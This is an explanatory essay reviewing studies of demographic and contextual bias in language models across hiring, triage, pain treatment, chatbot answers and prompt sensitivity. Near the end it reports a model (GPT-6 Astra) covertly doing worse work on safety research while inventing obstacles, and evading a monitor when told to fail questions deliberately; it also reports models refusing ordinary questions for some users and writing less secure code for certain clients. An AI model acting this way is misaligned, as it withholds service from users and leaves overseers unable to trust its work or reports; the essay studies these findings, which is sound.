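For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request. They kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. They gave a model the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, and had it rate each candidate from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

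The first test compared group outcomes on the unaltered files, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5. If only a 5 counted as a pass, women did better than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White ones. If a 4 was enough, White applicants came out ahead, and if a 3 was enough, there was hardly any difference. The estimates were imprecise, and even precise ones could not have shown whether the model was biased or some groups had sent in stronger applications.

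To separate the two, the researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. They changed names, titles and pronouns, drawing the names from North Carolina's voter file. They also replaced each candidate's college with one of three comparable Texas universities, picked at random so that the college would not indicate race. To check that the changes worked, they asked the models to state each candidate's race and sex, and the models that answered mostly identified them as intended.

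All eight models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, are now superseded. They generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones, with smaller racial gaps in Mistral's two models. For GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the prompt was reworded, when the model was told to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines, and when the interviews were removed. It also persisted when the employer was changed to a mostly White school district in West Virginia, which suggests that the model wasn't just matching teachers to the Texas district's diverse pupils.

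Other audits found penalties for some of the same groups. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) used 42 prompt templates to test the advice that models give about named people. Models gave worse advice for names associated with women and racial minorities, and the worst for Black women's names, according to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* That review also covers *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024), in which models wrote emails to job applicants about the outcome of their applications. The emails favoured White applicants over Hispanic ones, but the pattern was erratic and depended on the prompt. In a third study in the review, which used 750,000 prompts about hiring and salaries, the models favoured names typical of White women.

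These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers gave the models different tasks (rating a teacher's file, advising someone about a named person and writing an email), and a model could favour a group in one task and penalise it in another. Gaebler and colleagues similarly conclude that each application needs its own audit. They suspect that the last stage of training, in which developers teach a model to give acceptable answers, removes open discrimination but leaves traces that are hard to predict. Differences in the cue and the question format may also explain part of the conflict.

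A preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran, described in the pain-management review, had models judge job applications, loan applications and medical triage cases in which only the name changed. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

Even when swapping names clearly has no effect on a model's decisions, the model can still be biased against real applicants. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex from the original files, and GPT-3.5's pass rates for the different groups changed little. A simple statistical model could still predict an applicant's race and sex from the redacted text quite accurately. A name swap leaves in place other details that can act as proxies, such as dialect or jobs held mostly by women or mostly by men.

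### Company details and selective hiring

Researchers usually test models with short, simple prompts, while an employer's prompt would probably describe the company and how selective it is. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added such details to tests that models were already passing.

The experiment used 111 real résumés from information technology, with the names changed to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Eight language models each decided whether to interview the candidate. The four commercial models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and, for some tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded. The other four were open models from Google and Mistral, which anyone can download. Every prompt also contained one of four warnings against bias, from a short legal reminder to a long statement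 of fairness principles, and the main results are averages over the four warnings.

In the plain version, the warnings worked, and the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details from Meta, the commercial models selected Black candidates for interviews more often than White candidates with the same résumé, by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral's model rose from 2 points to 11. The largest gap in the study averaged 12 points and reached 15 for one combination of model, company details and warning.

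The gaps came and went in ways that nobody would have guessed from the prompt. When the commercial models had to reason in writing before deciding, the gap under Meta's details disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.)

Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. This was true for General Motors and Palantir as well as Meta. The gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones. Karvonen and Marks tested whether the praise for diversity on Meta's careers page explained the gaps by deleting those phrases, and the gaps stayed about the same size.

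Karvonen and Marks also removed the names from the résumés and added a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. Two of the colleges, Howard and Morehouse, are historically Black, and the other two, Georgetown and Emory, are mostly White and in the same cities. The open models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. Colleges also differ in prestige, so the line is not a pure cue for race. Karvonen and Marks think race is the main reason, because the gap shrank when they edited the models' internal signals for race, which they had located with other data.

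An employer reading the models' explanations would not have noticed any of this. The researchers searched the explanations that commercial models had given for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They then looked at Claude 4 Sonnet, which produces longer reasoning before it answers, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision changed with the cue on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never mentioned the candidate's race or gender.

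This is the most worrying of the hiring studies for anyone who relies on a passed test. The models and résumés were the same under the plain and realistic prompts, so a model's pass on one prompt is little evidence that it would pass on another. An employer would have to test the exact prompt it uses. Still, the realistic prompts mostly lacked a job description, which any real recruiter would include. Karvonen and Marks cite a large study that included job descriptions and locations and found gaps of only 1 to 2 points.

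### Emergency triage

In American emergency departments, a nurse usually gives each arriving patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index, from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). Women with heart attacks have historically waited longer for evaluation than men. *EQUITRIAGE*, published in May 2026 by Richard Young and Alice Matthews, tested whether language models would also treat women as less urgent.

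Young and Matthews built 9,346 matched pairs from the records of a Boston hospital. Each pair presented a patient's complaint, vital signs, history and medications in two versions, which differed in the stated gender and an invented first name. Five models assigned a level to every version: Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-4.1-Nano, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Nemotron-3-Super. Developers have since released newer models in several of these lines.

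The level changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. Young and Matthews had decided in advance to attribute any rate below 5% to chance, so they concluded that all five models were sensitive to gender. But they measured noise only for Gemini, where two of 499 repeated cases (0.4%) got a different level, and they used a different provider for that measurement than for the main test.

The audit also gives a rough noise figure for every model. In a "blind" version, the researchers deleted the name, age and gender from each case. This made the two cases in each pair identical, so any remaining flips should be noise. The last column of the table shows how many times the model rated the woman's case less urgent for each time it rated the man's case less urgent.

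| Model | Flip rate, gender and name changed | Flip rate, blind version | Woman less urgent, per man less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

For the last three models, decisions flipped no more often when the patient's gender changed than when nothing changed. The comparison is inexact, because a case without an age may be harder to judge consistently, but it weakens the claim that all five flip rates show sensitivity to gender. Most of Nemotron's 43.8% flip rate, the highest in the group, may come from instability rather than bias.

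DeepSeek's flip rate barely differed from its noise, but about 8% of pairs flipped against the woman and only about 4% against the man. In the blind version, the ratio of these two rates was 1.00. Gemini also leaned against women, but less strongly. GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral showed no clear lean, and Nemotron leaned slightly against men.

The tendency to rate women as less urgent was strongest for chest pain, where a mistake could be deadly. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10, a ratio of about 9 to 1. Gemini's ratio was almost 5 to 1. Young and Matthews call these disagreements rather than harms because nobody established which of the two urgency levels was right. They also cite a study of more than 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux, in which a model rated the same patient as less severe about 2.1% more often when the text described a woman.

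They then changed the gender and the name separately in the two models that leaned against women.

| What changed | DeepSeek: flip rate | DeepSeek: ratio | Gemini: flip rate | Gemini: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and name | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Name only, same gender and race | 9.9% | 1.02 | 18.5% | 0.82 |

DeepSeek showed a bias when only the stated gender changed, and a stronger one when the name changed to match. Gemini showed a bias only when both changed. Young and Matthews infer that the same bias can have opposite mechanisms in different models, so a fix for one model may not work for another.

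The DeepSeek result is more convincing than the Gemini one. Gemini's answers flipped more often when one thing changed than when both did, which is odd. Some of the extra flips may have occurred because the researchers ran Gemini's separate swaps through a different provider from the original cases. The name-only swap also replaced each name with another of the same gender, so it tests whether particular names matter but not whether the gender of a name does.

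Instructions to be fair helped less than they had in Tamkin and colleagues' study. A prompt to ignore demographics lowered Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 but left DeepSeek's at 2.12. GPT-4.1-Nano's flip rate rose from 9.9% to 38.1%, with more of the flips now going against men.

When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Gemini's ratio became a perfect 1.00, but it put 93% of patients in the most urgent level. Even with the ordinary prompt, the models matched the hospital's recorded level in only 35% to 44% of cases.

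An auditor who used only a group outcome test would have missed DeepSeek's lean and rated it one of the two fairest of the five models. Young and Matthews checked how often the patients at each level had needed admission to hospital. Among patients DeepSeek placed at the same level, the admission rates for female and male versions differed by at most 1.3 percentage points, which tied for the smallest gap of any model.

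### Pain treatment

In November 2026 the same two researchers published an audit of pain management, and this time they found almost no bias. Racial and ethnic minority patients in the United States get less pain treatment than White patients, so a model trained on medical text might be expected to copy the pattern. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* covers 17 models in 24 configurations, which differ in settings such as whether the model reasons before answering. The models include members of the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families. They range from older models such as GPT-4.1 mini to Reflection AI's Beam, which was released the month before the audit was published.

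The models judged six short cases that the researchers drafted with a language model and, in most configurations, 50 more that a clinician wrote for an earlier dataset. Each patient appeared as a man and as a woman of each of four races, with the identity either stated or suggested by a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on treatment, and the researchers compared the responses for each identity with those for a White man who had the same condition.

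None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. A nonsignificant result doesn't show that there is no difference, so Young and Matthews also tested whether the gaps were small enough to ignore. The gaps in pain ratings were small enough, with 237 of 238 differences on the clinician's cases reliably below a quarter of a point. The results for opioid decisions were less certain. Gaps of about 20 percentage points remained possible on the six drafted cases, although most gaps on the larger set were reliably below 10.

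Under a looser correction applied within each model, six differences were statistically significant, all favouring Black patients. The largest difference in treatment was in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on, which offered an opioid to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. All six differences appeared only when the prompt stated the patient's race.

The audit also shows how easily a test can miss bias or suggest bias that isn't there. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated it in 61% to 100% of answers. Repeated answers couldn't reveal bias, so the researchers removed the rating. Later, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. Most of that difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. The other patients scored an average of 0.13 points higher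 than Baker but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh, the second White male name, so the pattern was probably not racial.

Some of the null results carry little information. For each of the six drafted cases, the small Llama 3.2 model gave every patient the same pain rating. In nine of the 17 configurations that handled the clinician's cases, the model offered an opioid to at least 95% of White men, so it could hardly offer one more often to any other group. The clinician's reference answer was a low dose of an opioid in all 50 cases, so the test can't show whether a model withholds the drug when it should.

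The choice of model affected the answers much more than the patient's identity did. For the same White man, the share of answers recommending the high dose ranged from 6% with one model to 93% with another. Two copies of Gemma 3, served by different software at different numerical precision, differed by about 25 percentage points in that share.

It's hard to say why the triage audit found a bias against women and the pain audit did not. They used different tasks and mostly different models. Both tested DeepSeek, but in different versions, so the lack of bias in the pain audit could come from newer training or an easier question. The pain audit also used short prompts and required short answers. Its review cites another triage study, by Jarrett and colleagues, in which race, language and insurance status did not lower a patient's priority, but a psychiatric history, homelessness or substance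 use did. An audit limited to race and sex would have missed these effects.

### Combinations of attributes

Most of these studies report the effects of race and sex separately. Tamkin and colleagues, for instance, did not estimate whether the effect of being a woman differs between Black and White people. Averages can hide such differences, which researchers call intersectional, just as changing one input at a time hid the interaction in the loan formula.

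*EQUITRIAGE*, the triage audit, shows that assuming a model copies human prejudice can lead people to look for bias in the wrong patients. Gemini's overall ratio of 1.34 suggests a mild lean against women, but the ratio was 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44, slightly in women's favour, and 2.13 for those over 65. Among human doctors, the documented problem is worst for young women, whose death rate after a heart attack was more than twice that of men the same age. The audit also found that DeepSeek's lean was stronger for Hispanic women (2.79) than for Black women (1.92).

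Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, tested combinations of attributes on a much larger scale. They took questions about a single attribute from existing fairness benchmarks and added other attributes without changing the rest of the question, so that a "female employee" might become an "older female employee". This produced 479,066 new items, each paired with its original. Two of the four tasks have a correct answer, because the model has to recognise whether a text is biased or choose the least biased of several options. In the other two, the model continues a text or a conversation, and an evaluator scores the result for bias.

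For the tasks with correct answers, they count two kinds of change:

- **Aggravation** is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong when the attribute is added.
- **Masking** is the share of originally wrong answers that become correct.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 original items right. When an attribute is added, an aggravation rate of 5% means the model gets 45 of those 900 wrong, and a masking rate of 45% means it gets 45 of the other 100 right. Its accuracy is still 90%, although 90 answers have changed. The change from wrong to right is called masking because the added attribute hides a mistake that the model still makes without it.

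Zhang and colleagues tested ten models and found both kinds of change in the tasks with correct answers, even where average accuracy hardly moved. In the writing tasks, the shifts were larger and tended to go in one direction. Whether a second attribute made bias worse depended on the task and the group. The ranking of the models also changed with the combination of attributes, so a buyer who picked the fairest model on a single-attribute benchmark might have picked a different one after testing combinations.

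These items are about recognising and producing biased text, and none involves a job or loan application. The editing was also imperfect: experts checked a tenth of the pairs and approved 93.5% of them. In the other pairs they checked, about one in fifteen, something other than the attribute may have changed or the wording may have become unnatural.

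## Experiments on how the answer depends on who is asking

A chatbot user never sees the answer that someone with another name would have got. In a survey that Eloundou and colleagues cite, Muslim participants assumed that their names were among the main reasons a language model might assess them unfairly. They could not have checked this from their own conversations. Two users who typed the same words and compared answers would not learn much either. The model may answer even the same person differently on a second try, so a bias of this kind shows up only in averages over many answers.

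A tester can check whether a chatbot's answer depends on who is asking by sending the same request many times under different names. The tester can also vary other details, such as the user's dialect, schooling or reason for asking. The results are harder to judge than in hiring or triage, where two people with the same file should get the same decision. Most chatbot answers are open-ended, and some users may want an answer that reflects who they are.

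### Real requests under other names

When OpenAI ran its study of first-person fairness, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. The name came from Memory, a feature that saves details from earlier conversations, or from Custom Instructions, a profile users write themselves. Because the name was stored separately from the request, the researchers could rerun an old request with a different name and generate a new answer.

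Eloundou and colleagues used requests that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had sent between late 2023 and 9 January 2024, with personal information removed. They replayed only the first message of each chat, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next. A language model sorted about 11.4 million requests, and 30% fitted one of 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter, debugging code or identifying symptoms. The final collection held 1.1 million requests. The researchers generated responses to these requests while giving the users names typical of women and men, and of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White Americans.

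"ECE" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. When ChatGPT was asked for 5 "ECE" projects, how often it chose each meaning depended on the user's name. The difference between names vanished when the researchers replaced "5" with "some". They needed many requests because a tester who tried only one wording would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

### Subtracting the effect of chance

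To compare so many answers, the researchers used another language model, GPT-4o, as a grader. They gave it a request and two answers and asked whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. They didn't tell it which answer had gone to whom. When an earlier version of the instructions included that information, the grader labelled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, often even after the researchers had swapped the groups. They also showed it each pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever answer came first.

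Chance alone should produce forward stereotypes (education projects for the woman, engineering for the man) and reverse ones equally often, so the researchers subtracted the reverse rate from the forward rate. Suppose the model gives education projects to a woman with probability *p* and to a man with probability *q*, and the grader counts every mismatch as a stereotype. Then

forward rate − reverse rate = *p*(1 − *q*) − *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* − *q*.

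If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.4, the forward rate is 36%, the reverse rate is 16%, and the net score is 20%, which equals *p* − *q*. The flip rate would be only 4 points above its chance level.

Across the 66 tasks, the grader flagged reverse stereotypes in GPT-4o mini's answers about a tenth as often as forward ones, so chance accounted for little of what it flagged. Opposite effects on different requests can still cancel out in the net score, but Eloundou and colleagues rarely found requests where names shifted the answers away from a stereotype.

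### Small averages, larger effects in stories

On randomly chosen English requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% of response pairs. All six models in the study were OpenAI's, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, and newer models have since replaced them.

The stereotype rate varied widely between tasks. Open-ended requests produced the most stereotypes, probably because they leave the model the most freedom. When asked to write a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a stereotype rate above 2%, at least twenty times the overall rate. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers also had GPT-4o score the answers on nine aspects of quality, including accuracy and clarity, and found no statistically significant differences by gender or race.

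Stereotype rates were also roughly twice as high when the name came from Memory as when it came from Custom Instructions. This may be because the message introducing a user's Custom Instructions says that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests. An audit that used only one of these features could have misestimated the rate for the other by about a factor of two.

The rates were generally lower for race than for gender. Restaurant recommendations were an exception, since a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. Gender stereotypes were most common when the researchers compared White women's names with White men's, and least common for Asian names.

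The gender results are more trustworthy than the racial ones. The researchers asked a diverse group of people to rate 50 pairs of answers for gender stereotypes, and ran similar checks for race. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the average human rating was 0.86 for gender, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. Using models from Meta and Anthropic as graders did not substantially improve the agreement. A low measured rate of racial stereotypes may therefore mean that there were few, or that GPT-4o rated stereotypes differently from most people.

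Eloundou and colleagues also used GPT-4o to look for differences that were not necessarily harmful. It rated the language as simpler in the answer to the woman in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. In stories, the main character had female pronouns slightly more often when the user had a woman's name. With 100,000 requests in the general sample, even gaps of less than one percentage point could be statistically significant. But GPT-4o's ratings of which answers were simpler correlated only moderately with the human raters' (0.48). The researchers therefore treat this part of the study as a demonstration of the method.

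### Before and after reinforcement learning

The researchers also tested four of the models at an earlier stage of training. These versions had been trained to predict text and then trained on examples of how to follow instructions, but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the answers they prefer.

One user asked, "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini told "Melissa" that this was a ratio of adults to infants, and told "Anthony" that it related to chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The final model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

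Two answers can't establish a pattern, but this one held across a set of tasks that the researchers chose partly because those tasks showed bias. Harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common in the finished models than in the earlier versions. Based on a line fitted to all the results, the finished models had about a fifth of the earlier bias. Eloundou and colleagues credit reinforcement learning but allow that other late changes may have contributed.

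The 44:4 example suggests one way this could happen. When a model answers correctly, the user's name can influence the answer less. Stories have no correct answer, which may be why more of the bias remained in them.

### The measure in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI now runs a version of this test on new models and publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. In the new version, the user says "Hi, I'm Ashley" or "Hi, I'm Brian", the model greets them by name, and the user then asks for something, such as a fairy tale. GPT-4o still grades the answers.

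The test uses more than 600 requests that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. OpenAI considers them about ten times as hard as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by 10 to estimate the bias in normal use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, gives these scores:

| Model | Published score | Score before dividing by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 | 0.128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.00997 | 0.0997 |
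| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 | 0.088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 | 0.112 |

OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as on par with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's score is within the margin of error of the other two, so the table shows no clear trend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes the same test and charts the results for the three GPT-5.6 models.

A score of 0.0112 corresponds to a net difference of about 1.1% in ordinary use, more than ten times the 2024 figure for random requests. This doesn't show that the models became more biased. In the new test, the user mentions the name just before the request and the model repeats it, which probably gives the name more influence than one stored in the background. The requests also differ, and dividing by 10 is only a rough adjustment. The published scores are useful for comparing models on the same test but a poor guide to how often real users encounter stereotypes.

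The choice of requests also limits the comparison between models. The requests come from the weak spots of GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, so they may not reveal biases that a newer model has but GPT-4o mini lacked.

### Dialect, schooling and typing errors

Changing a stored name does not change what the user writes. Real users from different groups also write differently and ask about different things, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect bias caused by these differences. To study that bias, a tester has to change the message or give the model more information about the user.

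In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models statements in African American English and Standard American English, many of them paired to have the same meaning, and asked what the speaker was like. The method comes from sociolinguistics, where listeners judge recordings without knowing that they are hearing the same person in two dialects.

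The models associated African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. When asked to sentence a murderer to life in prison or death, they chose death for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. Yet when the researchers asked directly about Black people, the newer models, including GPT-4, gave mostly positive descriptions. Training on human feedback had evidently changed what the models wrote about race without removing their response to dialect. Other audits have found that names, dialect and explicit statements give different results.

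This experiment tested third-person fairness, because the models were judging a speaker. It also matters for users, because their dialect appears in every message they type, even if the chatbot isn't given their name. But the experiment did not measure whether people who write in African American English get worse help, and a model could judge a speaker negatively and still answer the question correctly.

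Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara measured the quality of help directly in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, also from 2024. They put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, and varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. The correct answers did not depend on the user, so any loss of accuracy meant worse help.

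GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama 3 model, all now obsolete, tended to be less accurate for users with less education or weaker English, and the drop was largest for users with both. Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography. Its refusals to less educated users were often condescending. It declined to discuss topics such as nuclear power and anatomy with some users from Iran and Russia, although it answered the same questions correctly for other users.

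These results are compatible with OpenAI's finding that names made no significant difference to the quality of answers, because a biography that describes someone's poor English is a much stronger cue than a first name, and OpenAI did not vary education. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot with such a biography, but a system that remembers past conversations could build up a similar one. Poole-Dayan and colleagues discuss ChatGPT's Memory for this reason.

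How users type can also reveal their circumstances. In *The Medium is the Message*, presented at the 2025 FAccT conference, Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts. They added typing errors, extra spaces, hesitant phrases or dramatic language, and in some versions changed or removed the patient's gender. They then used four language models to decide whether the patient should stay at home, come in for a visit or receive further tests.

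After these changes, the models were roughly 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to look after themselves at home. Dramatic and informal language had the largest effect. The models also made more mistakes about women than about men, even when the researchers removed explicit references to gender.

Typing errors are a standard robustness test, but here they also test fairness, because people with limited English or little experience of computers probably make more of them. Hedged wording is less clear-cut, because a patient who writes that the pain is "maybe, sort of" in the chest may be less certain about the symptom, and a doctor might reasonably take that into account. A different answer is harder to defend when the only change is an extra space. Researchers have since re-analysed MedPerturb, a related dataset, to find out how much more such changes shift the answers than ordinary rewording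 does.

### The user's purpose or affiliation

Some experiments keep the task the same and change what the work is for. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, did this in 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model that has since been superseded. The company asked the model to write programs, added details irrelevant to the code, such as where the client was based or which group the program was for, and then checked the code for security flaws.

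When prompts contained no politically sensitive details, 19% of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote had serious vulnerabilities, compared with 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused about 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full solution in its reasoning.

CrowdStrike suggested that the insecure code might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line, which could have given some words negative associations. It did not conclude that anyone had trained the model to write insecure code. The comparison can show that the description affects the code, but not why. The vulnerabilities are arguably worse for the client than the refusals, because a client who receives working code has no reason to look for a hidden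 flaw or to try another model, as they could after a refusal.

OpenAI reported a similar problem in its own model GPT-6 Astra in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026. Staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when it helped with some safety research, so they tested it on matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

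The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed about the work. Some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, gave grounds for doubt. OpenAI says the model would arguably have been right to refuse openly in many of these cases. The fault was that it did worse work without telling anyone.

This gap grew during reinforcement learning, whereas the gender stereotypes in the 2024 study shrank. The same kind of training can evidently reduce one dependence on the user and increase another. The developers of the 2024 models could reward answers that raters preferred, and raters can recognise a stereotype, but they may be less likely to notice when a model gives a worse answer than it could have.

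OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already indicated that this could happen. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to get questions about dangerous knowledge wrong on purpose and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately failed, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment tested whether Astra could do this when told to, not whether it tended to. But it shows the advantage of a matched comparison, which needs only the finished work and not the model's account of how it was produced.

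### Personalisation or worse service

Some answers should depend on who is asking. An invariance test is unsuitable for these cases because it treats any difference in the answers as a fault. Someone who says she is a doctor may want technical terms, and someone who mentions a nut allergy should get different recipes. OpenAI trains Astra to apply stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and dangerous challenges when OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18. The drawback is that the same limits apply to adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers.

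Names are a weaker basis for personalisation. Eloundou and colleagues argue that a chatbot that guesses from a name may please more users on average, but that names do not reliably reveal anyone's gender or race. Suppose that 60% of women and 40% of men prefer stories about a heroine. A chatbot that gives women heroines and men heroes satisfies 60% of its users, while one that gives everyone a heroine satisfies 50%, if there are equal numbers of women and men. Guessing from the name still disappoints 40% of users, and the chatbot could instead ask them what they prefer.

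Averages also don't show which differences people want. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, a summary of the 2024 study, gives the example of female protagonists in stories written for women, which some users might welcome and others might not. The study's raters judged whether differences were harmful stereotypes but did not say which answer they would rather have received, so their ratings don't show this either.

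When a request has a correct answer, a study can fairly easily distinguish personalisation from worse service. A less educated user may appreciate a simpler explanation of a scientific question, but a wrong explanation is worse service. Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted correct answers, CrowdStrike counted security flaws and OpenAI counted completed items, and none of these measures depends on the user's taste.

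Open-ended answers take more work to compare. Suppose a chatbot explains how to take a medicine, and uses simpler language for a user whose message contains spelling mistakes. A tester could have a pharmacist list the facts that any safe answer must include, and then mark both versions without knowing who received which. If the simpler version includes the maximum dose and the warning about alcohol, only the style has changed. If it leaves out the warning, the user has received worse advice. The tester could then show both versions to people who write like that user and ask which they prefer.

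A tester can also send the medicine question twice, once with spelling mistakes and once spelled correctly with an added line asking for simple language. The second version is a dependence test, because the model should simplify its answer. If it simplifies just as much for the spelling mistakes alone, it is treating a guess about the user as an instruction.

Users can judge for themselves only if they know what the system is using. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that companies deploying these models disclose how they personalise answers and test fairness at several levels, because deployers are closest to the users. It also recommends that the companies that build the models study how their development choices affect fairness, or give outside researchers enough information to do so. ChatGPT users already have a partial remedy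 for stored names, because they can delete individual memories or switch the feature off, but they have no comparable setting for their dialect or spelling.

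## Separating a real effect from the model's reaction to any rewording

A language model can change its answer when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning. If the same model also changes its answer when a tester changes the patient in a prompt from male to female, the rewording alone may have caused the change, not the patient's sex. Repeating the original prompt can't separate the two causes, because it only shows how much answers vary when the text stays the same, and the two prompts in a matched pair always differ in text.

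A medical audit by Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) has this weakness. They put phrases such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of 150 exam questions, and six models changed 20.3% of their answers. They did not report how often the answers changed when the same prompt was repeated, or when a neutral phrase came first. In one case, the phrase introduced a 45-year-old white man and the question then described a 25-year-old woman with double vision. If a model changed its answer there, the contradiction may have been the cause. The 20.3% therefore combines any effect of race and sex with random variation and the effect of an odd opening phrase.

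### How much wording and format matter

In 2024, Sclar and colleagues changed some models' scores by up to 76 percentage points by varying only the separators, capital letters and spacing in prompts, according to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025). *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes another study from that period, in which paraphrasing the instructions for 39 tasks changed both the scores and the ranking of 20 models that are now obsolete.

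Newer and larger models are less sensitive to rewording, but it still affects them. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity falls as models within a family get larger, and that models trained to follow instructions are almost always less sensitive than the versions they were built from. It also found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word, were more sensitive than ordinary models. Beam, the newest model in the pain-treatment audit, has this design. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-4, the more capable model, was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5 but still affected by it.

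Some of the apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on seven tasks, changing only the instructions for formatting the answer. Sensitivity differed sharply between models, and much of the loss in accuracy came from answers that the scoring program could not read. A fairness audit should therefore count unreadable answers separately from changed decisions within each group.

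Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of why prompts with the same meaning can get different answers. A model converts a prompt into a long list of numbers and calculates the probability of each possible next word from them. To a first approximation, the difference between the log probabilities for two prompts is at most

steepness of the function × distance between the two lists of numbers.

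Two prompts can mean the same thing to a reader even when the model's numerical representations of them are very different. Liu and Chu also found that the template, the standard text around a question, typically influenced the model's raw scores for possible answers more than the question itself did.

### A paraphrase as the comparison

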